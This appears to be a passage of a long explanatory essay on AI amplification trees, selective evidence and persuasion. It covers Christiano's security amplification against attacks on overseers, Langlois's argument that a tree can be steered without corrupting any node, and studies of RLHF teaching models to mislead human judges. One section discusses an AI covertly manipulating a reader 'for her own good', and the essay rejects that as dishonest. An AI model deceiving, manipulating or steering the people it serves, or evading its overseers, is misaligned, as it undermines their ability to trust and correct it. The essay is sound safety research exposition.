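We can calculate how far a selection of true statements can mislead. Suppose twenty cities have reported on whether a congestion charge was still reducing traffic after five years. Eight say it was and twelve say it wasn't. The reports are independent and equally strong. If charges have a lasting effect, a favourable report is twice as likely as it would be otherwise, and an unfavourable report is half as likely. Each favourable report therefore doubles the odds that charges have a lasting effect, and each unfavourable report halves them.

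A reader who starts at even odds and sees only the eight favourable reports will double her odds eight times:

2⁸ = 256

She is now at 256 to 1 in favour, or more than 99% confident. If she had seen all twenty reports, she would have doubled her odds eight times and halved them twelve times:

2⁸ ÷ 2¹² = 1/16

That is 16 to 1 against, or a probability of about 6%. Every report she read was accurate, and she combined them correctly. Her only error was to treat the eight reports as if nobody had selected them.

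If she knows that the tree shows every favourable report and leaves out the rest, the same eight reports are stronger or weaker evidence depending on how many reports the tree examined.

| Reports examined | Favourable reports shown | Odds for a reader who knows the rule and the total |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 256 to 1 in favour |
| 10 | 8 | 64 to 1 in favour |
| 16 | 8 | even |
| 20 | 8 | 16 to 1 against |

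A reader who knows both the rule and the total can work out how many unfavourable reports there were, so she loses nothing through the filter. If she knows only the rule, she has to guess the total. One sentence in the pages giving the number of cities the tree examined would settle this.

The wider the search, the more it misleads a reader who doesn't know about the filter. Even if charges have no lasting effect, a third of the reports will be favourable on average, so sixty reports would contain about twenty favourable ones. Each one doubles her odds, so twenty would take them past a million to one.

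### A prosecutor who hides nothing

A reader can know exactly how someone chose the evidence, see all the results, and still end up doing what the chooser wants. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, while the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides, for example, which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full outcome.

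Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If an investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones.

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation reports "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the innocent ones. When the judge hears "guilty", the chance that the report is right is therefore exactly one half. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when the chances are even, so she convicts 60 people. She acquits the other 40, who are all innocent. Her beliefs after the two reports average out to the 30% she started with:

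0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

No other investigation can get the prosecutor a higher conviction rate. The judge convicts only when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so at least half of the defendants she convicts are guilty. If she convicts a share p of all defendants, the guilty people she convicts make up at least p/2 of all defendants. Only 0.3 of defendants are guilty, so p/2 can't exceed 0.3, and p can't exceed 0.6.

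The judge understands all of this and isn't deceived. Her estimate of a 50% chance of guilt is correct. She still acts on the report because it contains some evidence and ignoring it wouldn't improve her verdicts. But following it doesn't improve them either. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, she correctly convicts 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is still right in 70. The prosecutor, however, gets 60 convictions instead of none.

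Disclosing the investigation's design reduces the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve from 100% to 60%. If the judge wrongly believed that the investigation always revealed the truth, he could choose one that reported "guilty" for everybody, and she would convict all 100. A judge who knew the design would ignore such a report. With disclosure, she also knows how uncertain each conviction is.

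This prosecutor never conceals a result, whereas the tree left out the unfavourable cities. Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a version in which he can withhold findings, as long as what he says is verifiable and the judge knows which investigation he ran. The possible outcomes are the same, roughly because a judge who knows what he looked for can take his silence as a bad sign. The councillor can't do that, because she doesn't know what the tree looked for.

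The prosecutor benefits because the judge wasn't going to convict anyway and a small change in her beliefs wouldn't alter her verdict, so evidence of innocence doesn't hurt his case. A councillor who is mildly opposed to a charge and has to vote yes or no is in a similar position to the judge, and the root's choice of subquestions is like the prosecutor's choice of investigation. The comparison is limited, though, because the courtroom has only two possible states, guilty and innocent. In a LessWrong discussion also called *Bayesian Persuasion*, an economist suggested the model as a way to think about persuasive AI, and one participant expected that listing the possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases.

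### Sharing only genuine studies

Few readers know as much about their sources as this judge does. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models readers who know much less. The paper studies the tobacco industry, whose research committee sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers in 1954. The pamphlet emphasised research that favoured the industry and questioned the rest. As part of its strategy, the industry promoted independent studies that happened to support its position.

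In the model, scientists compare two treatments. Treatment A works half the time, and treatment B works slightly more often, though nobody knows this at the start. In each round, the scientists who favour B test it several times, share the results with their neighbours and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policy makers run no tests and start out leaning towards A. They hear from some scientists and from a propagandist, who sees every result but passes on only those that favour A.

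In many of the simulations, the scientists became almost certain that B was better while the policy makers became almost certain that A was. No one had faked a study or kept one out of the scientific record. The propagandist had less success when policy makers listened to more scientists, when B was much better than A, and when the studies were large, since a large study rarely favors the worse option by chance. Adding more scientists often made things worse if each policy maker still listened to the same number of them, because the propagandist then had more results favoring A to share.

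Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist run studies and publish only the ones that support his position. His best strategy was to make each study as small as possible. If he has 1,000 patients and wants to discredit a treatment that works 55% of the time, he can run 1,000 one-patient studies and publish only the failures, about 450 of them. A single study of all the patients would almost certainly favour the treatment and leave him nothing to publish. A tree that divides its evidence among many nodes gives a similar advantage to whichever node selects from their answers, because reports based on less evidence point the wrong way more often.

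The policy makers are rational only in a limited sense, because they apply Bayes' rule to each result but treat the propagandist's results as if nobody had selected them. They can also count a study twice if a scientist and the propagandist both send it. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the effect was weaker but broadly similar. The model supports the claim that an undisclosed filter can overwhelm good evidence, but it doesn't show how often real readers fail to suspect one.

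Weatherall and colleagues then replaced the propagandist with a journalist who had no wish to mislead anyone and was the policy makers' only source. The journalist tried to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. This hid the fact that most results favoured B, so policy makers accepted B more slowly than they otherwise would have. The journalist's good intentions made the harm milder but didn't prevent it, whereas the propagandist often led policy makers to the wrong conclusion. In a third version, the journalist reported only surprising results, which sometimes led policy makers to the wrong treatment, but Weatherall and colleagues considered this finding ambiguous because it depended heavily on the size of the studies.

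### Justifying a conclusion and finding one out

The wording of a request can lead an honest tree to leave out unfavourable evidence. Suppose the councillor asks the tree to justify the claim that charges have a lasting effect. The root then asks for cities where traffic stayed down. The twelve unfavourable reports don't answer that subquestion, so a node that leaves them out is doing what the root asked. If she instead asks whether charges have a lasting effect, the root has to find out what happened in all twenty cities, and the unfavourable reports are part of the answer.

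The two requests also differ in what she can learn from the conclusion. Suppose an inquiry reaches the right answer 90% of the time, whether that answer is yes or no. If she starts at even odds and the answer is yes, she should move to 9 to 1, because a yes is nine times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. A tree that has to justify the claim concludes yes in both cases, so she learns nothing from its conclusion. She can rely only on the quality of the supporting argument, and a selected argument can exploit her weaknesses.

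Selecting for conviction can also favour qualities other than evidence. In *Change My View*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia analysed 3,051 debates from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a mark to any reply that changes their mind. Replies were more likely to succeed if they conceded a point (a coefficient of +0.86 in the statistical model) or showed empathy (+0.39), and slightly less likely if they used reasoning and evidence (−0.16). A language model labelled the replies, with limited human checking, and the evidence label may include replies that merely mentioned evidence. These results are correlations, and politeness or the topic might explain them.

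Freeborn and colleagues suggest that concession creates agreement on background assumptions, so that the other person gives later evidence more weight. If they are right, a sincere concession can help a reader reason well. But a tree that ranks drafts by predicted agreement would select a concession for its effect on the score, whether or not any good evidence followed.

An inquiry can still filter the evidence. The root may keep the most compelling of ten answers, or give both sides equal space as the journalist did. A justification can be harmless if the reader knows what she is getting. For example, the councillor may want the best case for the charge to rehearse for a debate. The tree should then say that it examined twenty cities and used the eight that favoured the charge. If she wants to know what to believe, the tree should reach a verdict before explaining it. It may still choose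 reasons that make the verdict look better supported than it is, but the verdict will at least depend on the evidence.

### Steering a reader for her own good

The tree could also mislead its reader on purpose, out of kindness. Suppose the councillor asks for a case for keeping an old road bridge open, and the nodes find strong evidence that the bridge will fail this winter. She votes tonight and distrusts engineering models, so a frank report would probably not change her vote, but a page of photographs of collapsed bridges, picked because they look like hers, would. An assistant that cared about her and the people who drive across the bridge might well send the photographs. She might even be grateful once she had studied the evidence properly.

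If that is right, catching a system manipulating someone doesn't prove that it is misaligned. The argument applies especially to HCH, the idealised tree of humans, because a perfect HCH does what its human would do with enormous resources and time to think. A person who never misleads anyone in ordinary life might do so to prevent a disaster, and HCH will see many more chances to prevent one. Misalignment also becomes harder to detect, because manipulation isn't a reliable warning sign if an aligned system sometimes manipulates people for their own good.

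In theory, too, good intentions don't guarantee openness. Kamenica and Gentzkow found that a sender may reveal less when its preferences are closer to the receiver's.

Whether this argument succeeds depends on what "aligned" means. If it means doing what the reader would want if she were better informed, a benevolent manipulator can qualify. It can't qualify under the stricter standard of corrigibility, which the tree was meant to preserve, because deliberate covert steering is dishonest even when the motive is kind.

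Another good reason to insist on the stricter standard is that the assistant could be wrong, both in its guess that the councillor's values would lead her to approve later and in its belief about the bridge. If she gets a frank report, she can phone an engineer who might find the error, but the photographs give her nothing to check. She could also agree in advance to some forms of influence, for instance by telling the assistant to be blunt and graphic about safety, which would make them persuasion by Carroll and colleagues' criterion. Even philosophers who think manipulation is sometimes justified often hold that an honest method would be better if available.

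However, a strict definition of corrigibility doesn't make the human at the start of the process corrigible. If the person whose answers train the first model would send the photographs, a faithful copy would send them too, and the induction would start from a model that is kind but not corrigible. The training therefore needs someone who won't steer the reader even in an emergency. That person would tell the councillor what the evidence shows, how certain it is and why she might be inclined to dismiss it, then leave the vote to her, even though she might still vote to keep the bridge open.

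## Does splitting questions into small pieces protect the people who answer and read them?

Even if a person has a rule never to steer a reader, whatever the emergency, a clever enough argument could convince her that this emergency is different. Every copy of her in the tree would find the argument equally convincing. To deal with this danger, Christiano proposed security amplification, which splits each question so finely that no node reads enough at once to be talked into anything. If this works, it protects the nodes but not the councillor, who reads two whole pages.

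### Attacks and lapses

Christiano uses "attack" to mean a message, or a series of messages, that makes an agent stop cooperating with the person it is talking to. Cooperating includes being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions. An attack could be a clever argument, a threat, or a phrase that happens to trigger a strange failure.

Attacks are harder to handle than random lapses. Suppose each node goes wrong at random on one day in a million. If three copies vote on every answer, the chance that two or more go wrong on the same day is about three in a trillion. Voting is useless against an attack, because an argument that corrupts one copy will corrupt all three.

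William Saunders explains in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) that the first corrupted copy can also pass the attack on to others. A bigger tree has more copies that might encounter an attack, so the risk grows with the size of the tree.

Christiano's defence relies on attacks being complex. Suppose we can measure the complexity of a query, and that nodes can split any query into simpler ones until they reach a basic level, k₀. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. If kᴬ is greater than k₀, the group can split every dangerous query until all the pieces are too simple to contain an attack. An attack on the group must therefore be more complex than the simplest attack on an individual. Designers can then build a group out of such groups, which should be even harder to attack. Christiano wants each round to multiply the attacker's work,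 so that nobody could find an attack after a realistic number of rounds.

### Measuring the complexity of a question

To define complexity, Christiano imagines someone asking him for a random query. He might type random characters or ask about something in his own life. Half the time, he thinks of a random question and then picks one of the subquestions that would come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the chance that he produces the query Q, its complexity is

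k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A query with a 1 in 1,024 chance has a complexity of 10 bits, and each extra bit halves the chance.

This definition makes a subquery simpler than its parent if many different parents could have led to it. Suppose M equally likely parent queries, each with probability µ(Q), all lead to the same subquery Q′, and each parent has N subqueries. Christiano picks a parent and then one of its subqueries half the time, so

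µ(Q′) ≥ M × µ(Q) ÷ 2N

The subquery is therefore simpler than its parent whenever M is greater than 2N. With 16 subqueries per parent, a subquery must have more than 32 (2⁵) possible parents to be simpler, so it must leave out about 5 bits of information about which parent it came from. Christiano's example is "when did [a] happen?" Someone who sees only this subquery can't tell whether it came from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu.

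With 320 possible parents, each split makes the query at least ten times as likely. A query that Christiano had a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of producing would need at most 22 splits to reach a 1 in 10⁸ chance.

These two numbers are also his rough limits for safety. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ (100 million) queries would not include an attack, but fairly unsafe assuming this of 10³⁰. He didn't know where between them attacks would start to appear. He had in mind a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist whom colleagues had briefed on every known problem.

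He thought people could test the lower number directly. He estimated that someone who writes a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce 2 million. He guessed that people trying to find attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. A year's work by ten people would then be equivalent to between 20 million and 2 billion random queries. If 100 million random queries contained no attack, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100 million queries are attacks.

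The safety limits are intuitions about how robust careful people are. Christiano was also sure that his definition of complexity wasn't the right one and expected to find a better one. The derivation does show that a good split has to hide the purpose of the original question from the node that answers the piece.

### Ten to 38 words

Saunders distinguishes between two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day for each task and can read as much of the material as she has time for. A low-bandwidth overseer can read only inputs from a fixed, finite set, and the answers to her own subqueries must come from that set too. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* gives a sense of what Christiano's two numbers allow her to see:

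| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| A grey image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

A node can still work on a long document, because it can pass along material without looking at it. Christiano called this procedure meta-execution. A node might receive the message "the sentence with list of words [x]", where [x] is a pointer, a label for something stored elsewhere. The node can ask other nodes questions about [x], and each sees one small part. Together they build a description of what the sentence means, although none of them reads the whole sentence.

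He illustrated the benefit with an agent that fails badly whenever it encounters the phrase "not playing solitaire". The agent doesn't know this, so it can't look out for the phrase. In a low-bandwidth tree, an attacker who puts the phrase in the input achieves little, because a different node handles each word. The attacker would have to get the nodes to write the phrase themselves. The nodes can make this difficult by varying their wording at random. If a node chooses each of the three words from ten natural alternatives, it produces the exact phrase one time in a thousand.

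Saunders pointed out that if inputs are restricted like this, a person can receive only a finite number of different messages, so somebody could record her answer to each one and replace her with a lookup table. Anyone who doubts that a tree of lookup tables could do some task should therefore doubt that a tree of low-bandwidth humans could do it.

### Safe fragments and a persuasive whole

Suppose a low-bandwidth tree receives the councillor's request for a convincing case. In the original tree, a node had to predict how a councillor who trusts comparisons and rarely asks about examples would react to a paragraph. That query is complex by Christiano's measure because few parent questions could have led to it. A node could also easily guess from it that someone wants to persuade the councillor. The low-bandwidth tree would have to split the query up, with one node reporting whether the paragraph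 compares cities, another reporting how much this reader trusts comparisons, and others combining their answers into a score of 8.

The last step was to find the largest of 5, 4 and 8. Countless parent questions could lead to that query, so it is about as simple as a query can be. But this step selected the argument, with the help of her blind spot. Christiano's measure covers whether a message could corrupt the node that reads it, but not what the rest of the tree will do with that node's answer.

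Attacks also differ from requests for persuasion in what the nodes are trying to do. An attacker controls the input, but the nodes control how they process it, and the attacker has to overcome their efforts to avoid creating messages that would exploit their own weaknesses. When the councillor asks for a convincing case, no outsider is working against the tree. The nodes still keep their messages to each other safe, but they also look for whatever will convince her.

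She then reads far more than any node is allowed to. At the rate Saunders gives for ordinary English, there are more than 10⁶⁰⁰ possible two-page texts of about 800 words. An argument can also mislead her without being an attack in Christiano's sense, because an ordinary mistake about traffic is enough. The careful reviewer in the earlier calculation missed one flawed argument in twenty, so about 4 bits of selection were enough to find one she would accept. Christiano hoped that finding an attack on a well-briefed overseer would take more than 26 bits. A tree that picks the best of a million drafts applies about 20. The comparison is rough, because drafts of an argument aren't random queries, but it suggests that misleading a reader could take far less selection than attacking the nodes.

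The tree could protect her by giving her very little to read. If it can return only "yes", "no" or "unclear", it has almost no room to exploit how she reads. But she would have to take the verdict on trust and would have no reasons to give the other councillors.

### Checking an argument in pieces

It might be better to have a low-bandwidth tree check the argument before she reads it. Christiano considered this for what he called unreasonably compelling arguments, which convince people without giving them good grounds. He was mainly worried about arguments from intelligences more powerful than humans, but the method would also apply to the five-city comparison.

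A node would ask whether [x] follows from [a] and [b], where each letter points to part of the argument, and would decide in general terms how to check a step of that kind. It would not read the argument and consult its intuition. Christiano considers an evaluation bad if a person who fully understood how it had worked wouldn't think it should have persuaded her. If the argument still seems convincing after such a check, either an individual step is wrong or the person is mistaken about what the steps show together. The tree can deal with a wrong step by splitting it further.

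A mistake about the whole is harder to remove. An attacker might construct an argument that convinces someone, then convinces her again when she reviews a summary of how she evaluated it, and again when she reviews a summary of that review, and so on without end. Further rounds of security amplification wouldn't help against such an argument. Christiano found it very hard to think of a plausible example, and wondered whether an argument that passed every review might be convincing for reasons the person endorses.

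The councillor's blind spot may be an example. A summary of her evaluation would include the fall in traffic in five comparable cities after a charge began, and her conclusion that charges work. She rarely asks how examples were chosen, so this would look reasonable to her, and so would a summary of her review. Every step in the record is sound, but the unfavourable cities are missing from it.

An overseer who does ask about examples would catch the problem, so the check can help if the people who do the checking don't share the reader's weakness. Christiano also suggested a technique that might work even if they do. When an argument relies on an intuition that nobody can break down, the tree can change the details at random and see whether the intuition survives. Suppose that eight of twenty cities reported a lasting fall in traffic, and a node replaces the five chosen cities with five picked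 at random. The chance that all five are favourable is

(8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) = 0.4%

The new comparison would almost certainly include a city where traffic gradually returned, and even a reader who never asks about examples would notice that. But the comparison will only be made if some node thinks of changing the cities, and a root still trying to convince the councillor has no reason to ask for this.

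Christiano thought it more likely that this kind of checking would prove impossible, so people would have to judge arguments directly. He considered this largely an empirical question that people could investigate without powerful AI, by acting as the nodes themselves. He had spent part of a summer experimenting with meta-execution in a programming project, which made him significantly more optimistic.

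### Steering the tree without corrupting a node

An attacker may not need to corrupt any node. Langlois argued in the prize-winning part of his comment on *Prize for probable problems* that restricting what nodes can see does little to limit what the whole tree can compute.

Langlois's argument uses the Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can run any program. It has a long tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and a fixed table of rules that determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which state the machine enters next. Langlois observed that meta-execution could imitate a Turing machine by storing the tape behind one pointer and the head's position behind another. A node would only need to see something like "state 3, symbol 1" and reply "write 0, move right, go to state 5". Such messages couldn't corrupt anyone, but together they could carry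 out any computation an attacker wanted, within the limits of the tree's resources.

This shows that meta-execution could support such a tree, not that every tree would behave this way. A well-trained node might refuse to treat a document as a program. But Langlois suspected that any tree useful enough to answer general questions would be open to this kind of control, because systems can often run arbitrary programs even when nobody designed them to. He gave the example of return-oriented programming, in which an attacker adds no code to a computer but controls the order in which existing pieces of code run, combining individually harmless pieces to make the computer do what the attacker wants.

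Nobody in the thread answered this point. Christiano's standard suggests a partial reply, because he measured security by how hard it is to find a harmful input, so a system can be secure even if harmful inputs exist. Langlois himself thought that some sequence of inputs could probably make humans carry out arbitrary computations, yet most documents have no such effect on us. The objection is still serious for security amplification, because evidence that individual nodes are safe is only weak evidence that an input controlling the tree is hard to find.

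This reply doesn't help much with requests for persuasion. The councillor's four questions already amount to a short search program. The root wrote it in response to an ordinary request, so nobody had to hide it in a document.

Langlois also passed on a point from Saunders. Designers might have to accept that harmful inputs exist and hope that they are rare or seldom work. But if each node sees less, the tree may be less able to recognise and avoid those inputs, so splitting could make the whole tree less safe even if it makes each node safer.

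The 2026 experiment in which delegating subtasks failed to detect deception is consistent with this, although it didn't test security amplification or limit its pieces to a few words. A commenter on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* had proposed a closer test, in which a malicious expert recommends deceptive actions in a simulated environment and a tree has to catch all of them without any node knowing the context. The reply was that the test would be interesting but there were no plans to run it.

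### Knowledge that doesn't fit in a fragment

Low-bandwidth nodes may also lose the knowledge that makes people helpful. Dai argued this in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, starting with the example of translation. A fluent speaker can translate a French sentence without being able to explain everything she knows about French. She can draw on much of that knowledge only when she sees a whole sentence, so a tree that shows her one word at a time can't use it.

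Christiano accepted this loss. He wrote that after enough rounds the tree might contain no knowledge of French and be able to do little more than recommend a dictionary. He called the result an impoverished overseer that can respond only to the billion most common queries.

Dai argued that corrigibility might suffer in the same way. He noticed that when he tries to help someone and keep them in control, he builds a picture of the person from what he knows about people in general. He uses it to work out what the request means, then weighs the request against the person's values and their need to stay in charge. He couldn't fully explain how he did any of this. An overseer who saw only fragments would lack this knowledge, and Dai expected her to take requests too literally and miss ambiguities without realising it.

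If the councillor asked a friend for "a convincing case", the friend would probably understand that she doesn't want to be fooled, even though she didn't say so, but a literal overseer would look for whatever convinces her. So splitting the question, which protects a node from clever arguments, may also remove the common sense that would have stopped the node from treating her request as a search for her weak spots.

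Dai saw the same dilemma in asking people outside the tree for the knowledge it lacks. Showing an outside expert large pieces of material risks corrupting the expert and then learning from corrupted answers, but showing only small pieces again misses most of what the expert knows.

Christiano's answer was to ask less of the overseer at the start. He hoped to find a small core of reasoning that would become more competent as the tree grew, without carrying out any incorrigible optimisation. It could start out poor at understanding users and noticing ambiguity, then improve with more computation and information about the world. On this view, the early system may be wrong about what the user wants, as long as it isn't working against them.

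Dai doubted that this was safe enough in the meantime. He thought that a system that understood people less well than a typical human assistant does would have to refuse many requests or make more mistakes than the assistant. Christiano didn't agree that such a system would necessarily be substantially more dangerous, because understanding the user is only one of many things that make an assistant safe.

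Saunders also replied to Dai that the overseers could prepare. A node has little time and information while the tree is running, but its human could receive long training beforehand. AI researchers could write an "overseer's manual" on how splitting a task can change its meaning, and could test the overseers with difficult queries before relying on them. The manual could include a rule never to rank arguments by how convincing a reader would find them. But a node that sees only three numbers can't tell whether the rule applies, so the manual would also need rules for how nodes label the numbers they pass on.

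Dai thought that if the manual had to cover everything, the people would be acting as "human transistors", carrying out an algorithm somebody else had written. He asked why the designers shouldn't just run the algorithm on a computer. Christiano replied that the algorithm might be far too slow to run directly, and that amplification could train a fast model to approximate it. He added that even a person who sees only small inputs can respond more flexibly than a hand-written program.

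Christiano also sketched how a low-bandwidth tree might interpret a sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. A node cuts the sentence into two phrases, asks other nodes what each phrase could mean, and asks how plausible the combinations are. The sentence has 20 words, so there are 19 places to cut it, and each phrase then has to be interpreted the same way. He said finding a less obvious reading would take a much deeper search, and perhaps a large database of how people use such expressions. He believed nodes could do useful work on inputs this small, but in this example they need a lot of work to recover a meaning that a reader would understand immediately.

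### Mistakes in the splitting itself

Even if low-bandwidth nodes were perfectly secure, the way they split a task could introduce new flaws. A commenter raised this with Christiano in a later exchange about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the actions it tries. A model that learns from an overseer's ratings may discover answers that exploit weaknesses in the overseer's judgment.

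Christiano suggested keeping the model's behaviour close to an imitation of the overseer. He described such solutions as tricky but possibly helpful, and thought the weaknesses would need fixing anyway. He argued that searching through many actions for the highest-rated one is a good way to solve problems, so a competitive system has to be able to do it safely. He mostly hoped that security amplification would make this possible.

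The commenter had already assumed a low-bandwidth overseer, and worried that people can make mistakes when they split a task, as they do when they write a program. The councillor's four questions could be such a mistake, and a test for attacks on the nodes wouldn't reveal it.

The commenter also saw an advantage in letting the overseer do the searching. Ordinary reinforcement learning tries actions without understanding the situation, so its designers have to choose the safety limits in advance. An overseer can adjust the search to the case, for example by deciding how many candidates to try and which kinds to avoid. For the councillor, that could mean comparing three arguments instead of a thousand. But an overseer can choose well only if she knows what the search is for, and a good split is supposed to hide that from her.

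Christiano himself wrote that security amplification removes weaknesses that come from the human, but not those that the learning process introduces. He also wrote that it cannot directly protect an overseer from the model she is training. The second limit matters for approval-based amplification, which trains the model on the overseer's ratings. Its designers would need some other way for her to understand what the model is doing.

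Designers could avoid some of these difficulties by using high-bandwidth overseers, who can read a whole request and notice what it only implies. Saunders thought people could already build some version of this, and that it might be a temporary solution for limited tasks. But it wouldn't stay secure as the tree grew. A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* also worried that it would look safe enough to tempt governments to use it before anyone had solved the problem of attacks.

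Under Saunders's post, commenters discussed combining the two approaches. A high-bandwidth tree could design the core of reasoning for a low-bandwidth one, which unaided humans might not be clever enough to do. One commenter objected that a corrupted tree's design could contain a hidden attack that would corrupt the people who checked it. Another replied that a tree of 10²⁰ nodes would probably fail, but one of 10¹⁵ might be safe and still large enough to produce a good design. The numbers were only illustrative, and people would still be checking a design that a tree had written for their approval.

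Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible, but that it had become clear to him that meta-execution couldn't work on its own. In another discussion, one researcher thought a low-bandwidth overseer was unlikely to be competitive with other ways of building AI. If that is right, developers will probably use overseers who read long passages and are exposed to persuasive text in much the same way as the councillor.

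## What happens in practice when answers are selected for how convincing people find them?

The figures used so far for overseers who read whole passages, such as the reviewer who catches 95% of flawed arguments, were invented. Experiments on real people can test more directly the worry that persuasive passages will mislead these overseers. That worry combines three claims: that AI-written arguments change people's minds, that choosing answers by people's reactions selects the arguments that do, and that answers chosen this way are less accurate. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a tree could find very persuasive arguments that were also the best ones available.

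### How far an AI can move people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table gives the average shift towards the stance, compared with the control group.

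| Persuader | Number of people | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | – | about 13 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Their improvement afterwards was too small to distinguish from chance.

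The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes and how quickly. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

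Most of this had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect and the effect on donations were no longer detectable. But a councillor who reads her two pages in the afternoon and votes in the evening would vote before the effect faded.

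She reads a document, though, rather than holding a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared the two formats in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) and found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. Their figures imply that the message alone still moved people by about 7 points.

The claim that AI can persuade people is therefore well supported, at least for paid participants who agree to read. The results against experts are unusually strong. In the earlier experiments surveyed in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), AI and human persuaders most often did about equally well.

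### What training on approval selects for

None of this shows that a system will find persuasive arguments when nobody has asked it to persuade. The evidence for that comes mainly from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots. People rate answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their ratings, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Approval-based amplification has the same structure, except that the rater has a tree of AI subagents to help her.

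*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes answers better or only more convincing. In one task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them. In the other task, a second model wrote short programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

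| Task | Rise in approval after training | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model built from general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. After training, the model supported wrong answers with invented statistics or with real passages picked from the story, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of apparent correctness, the model misled people far less often when it was wrong. Even before training, however, the readers misjudged more than 40% of the answers to the story questions, which is little better than chance.

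People often cited these results as a natural example of a model learning to mislead. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later examined the code and identified two serious problems in the story task. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained saw a shortened story, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Under these conditions, the model could still learn to be convincing even though it couldn't learn to answer correctly.

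Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, gave both models the full story, and switched to a newer model that could read it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and higher reward no longer came with fewer correct answers. When they cut the story short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original result had also depended on other details of the setup. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. They found a milder version of the same fault in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off.

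In the version of the critique posted on LessWrong, Wen and colleagues replied that truncating long inputs is common outside the largest laboratories, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate supervisors who don't have time to check a long text. They still regarded the misleading behaviour as unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

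The dispute narrows the claim about selection. A model that can find the truth will often win approval by telling it to a judge who can recognise it, so training on approval doesn't always favour misleading answers. The risk of being misled is greatest when the model lacks the information to answer correctly and the judge doesn't know enough to notice the error. An amplification tree could easily meet both conditions. Its reader can't check the whole answer, and a node that sees only a fragment may know as little as the model with the shortened story. Unlike that model, the tree has other nodes that can look up what is missing, if the root asks them to.

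### Finding the readers who can be fooled

Chandna and colleagues didn't dispute that optimising for people's feedback creates an incentive to mislead them. Carroll had already studied this incentive in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). In that study, another AI model played the users, who gave feedback by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down.

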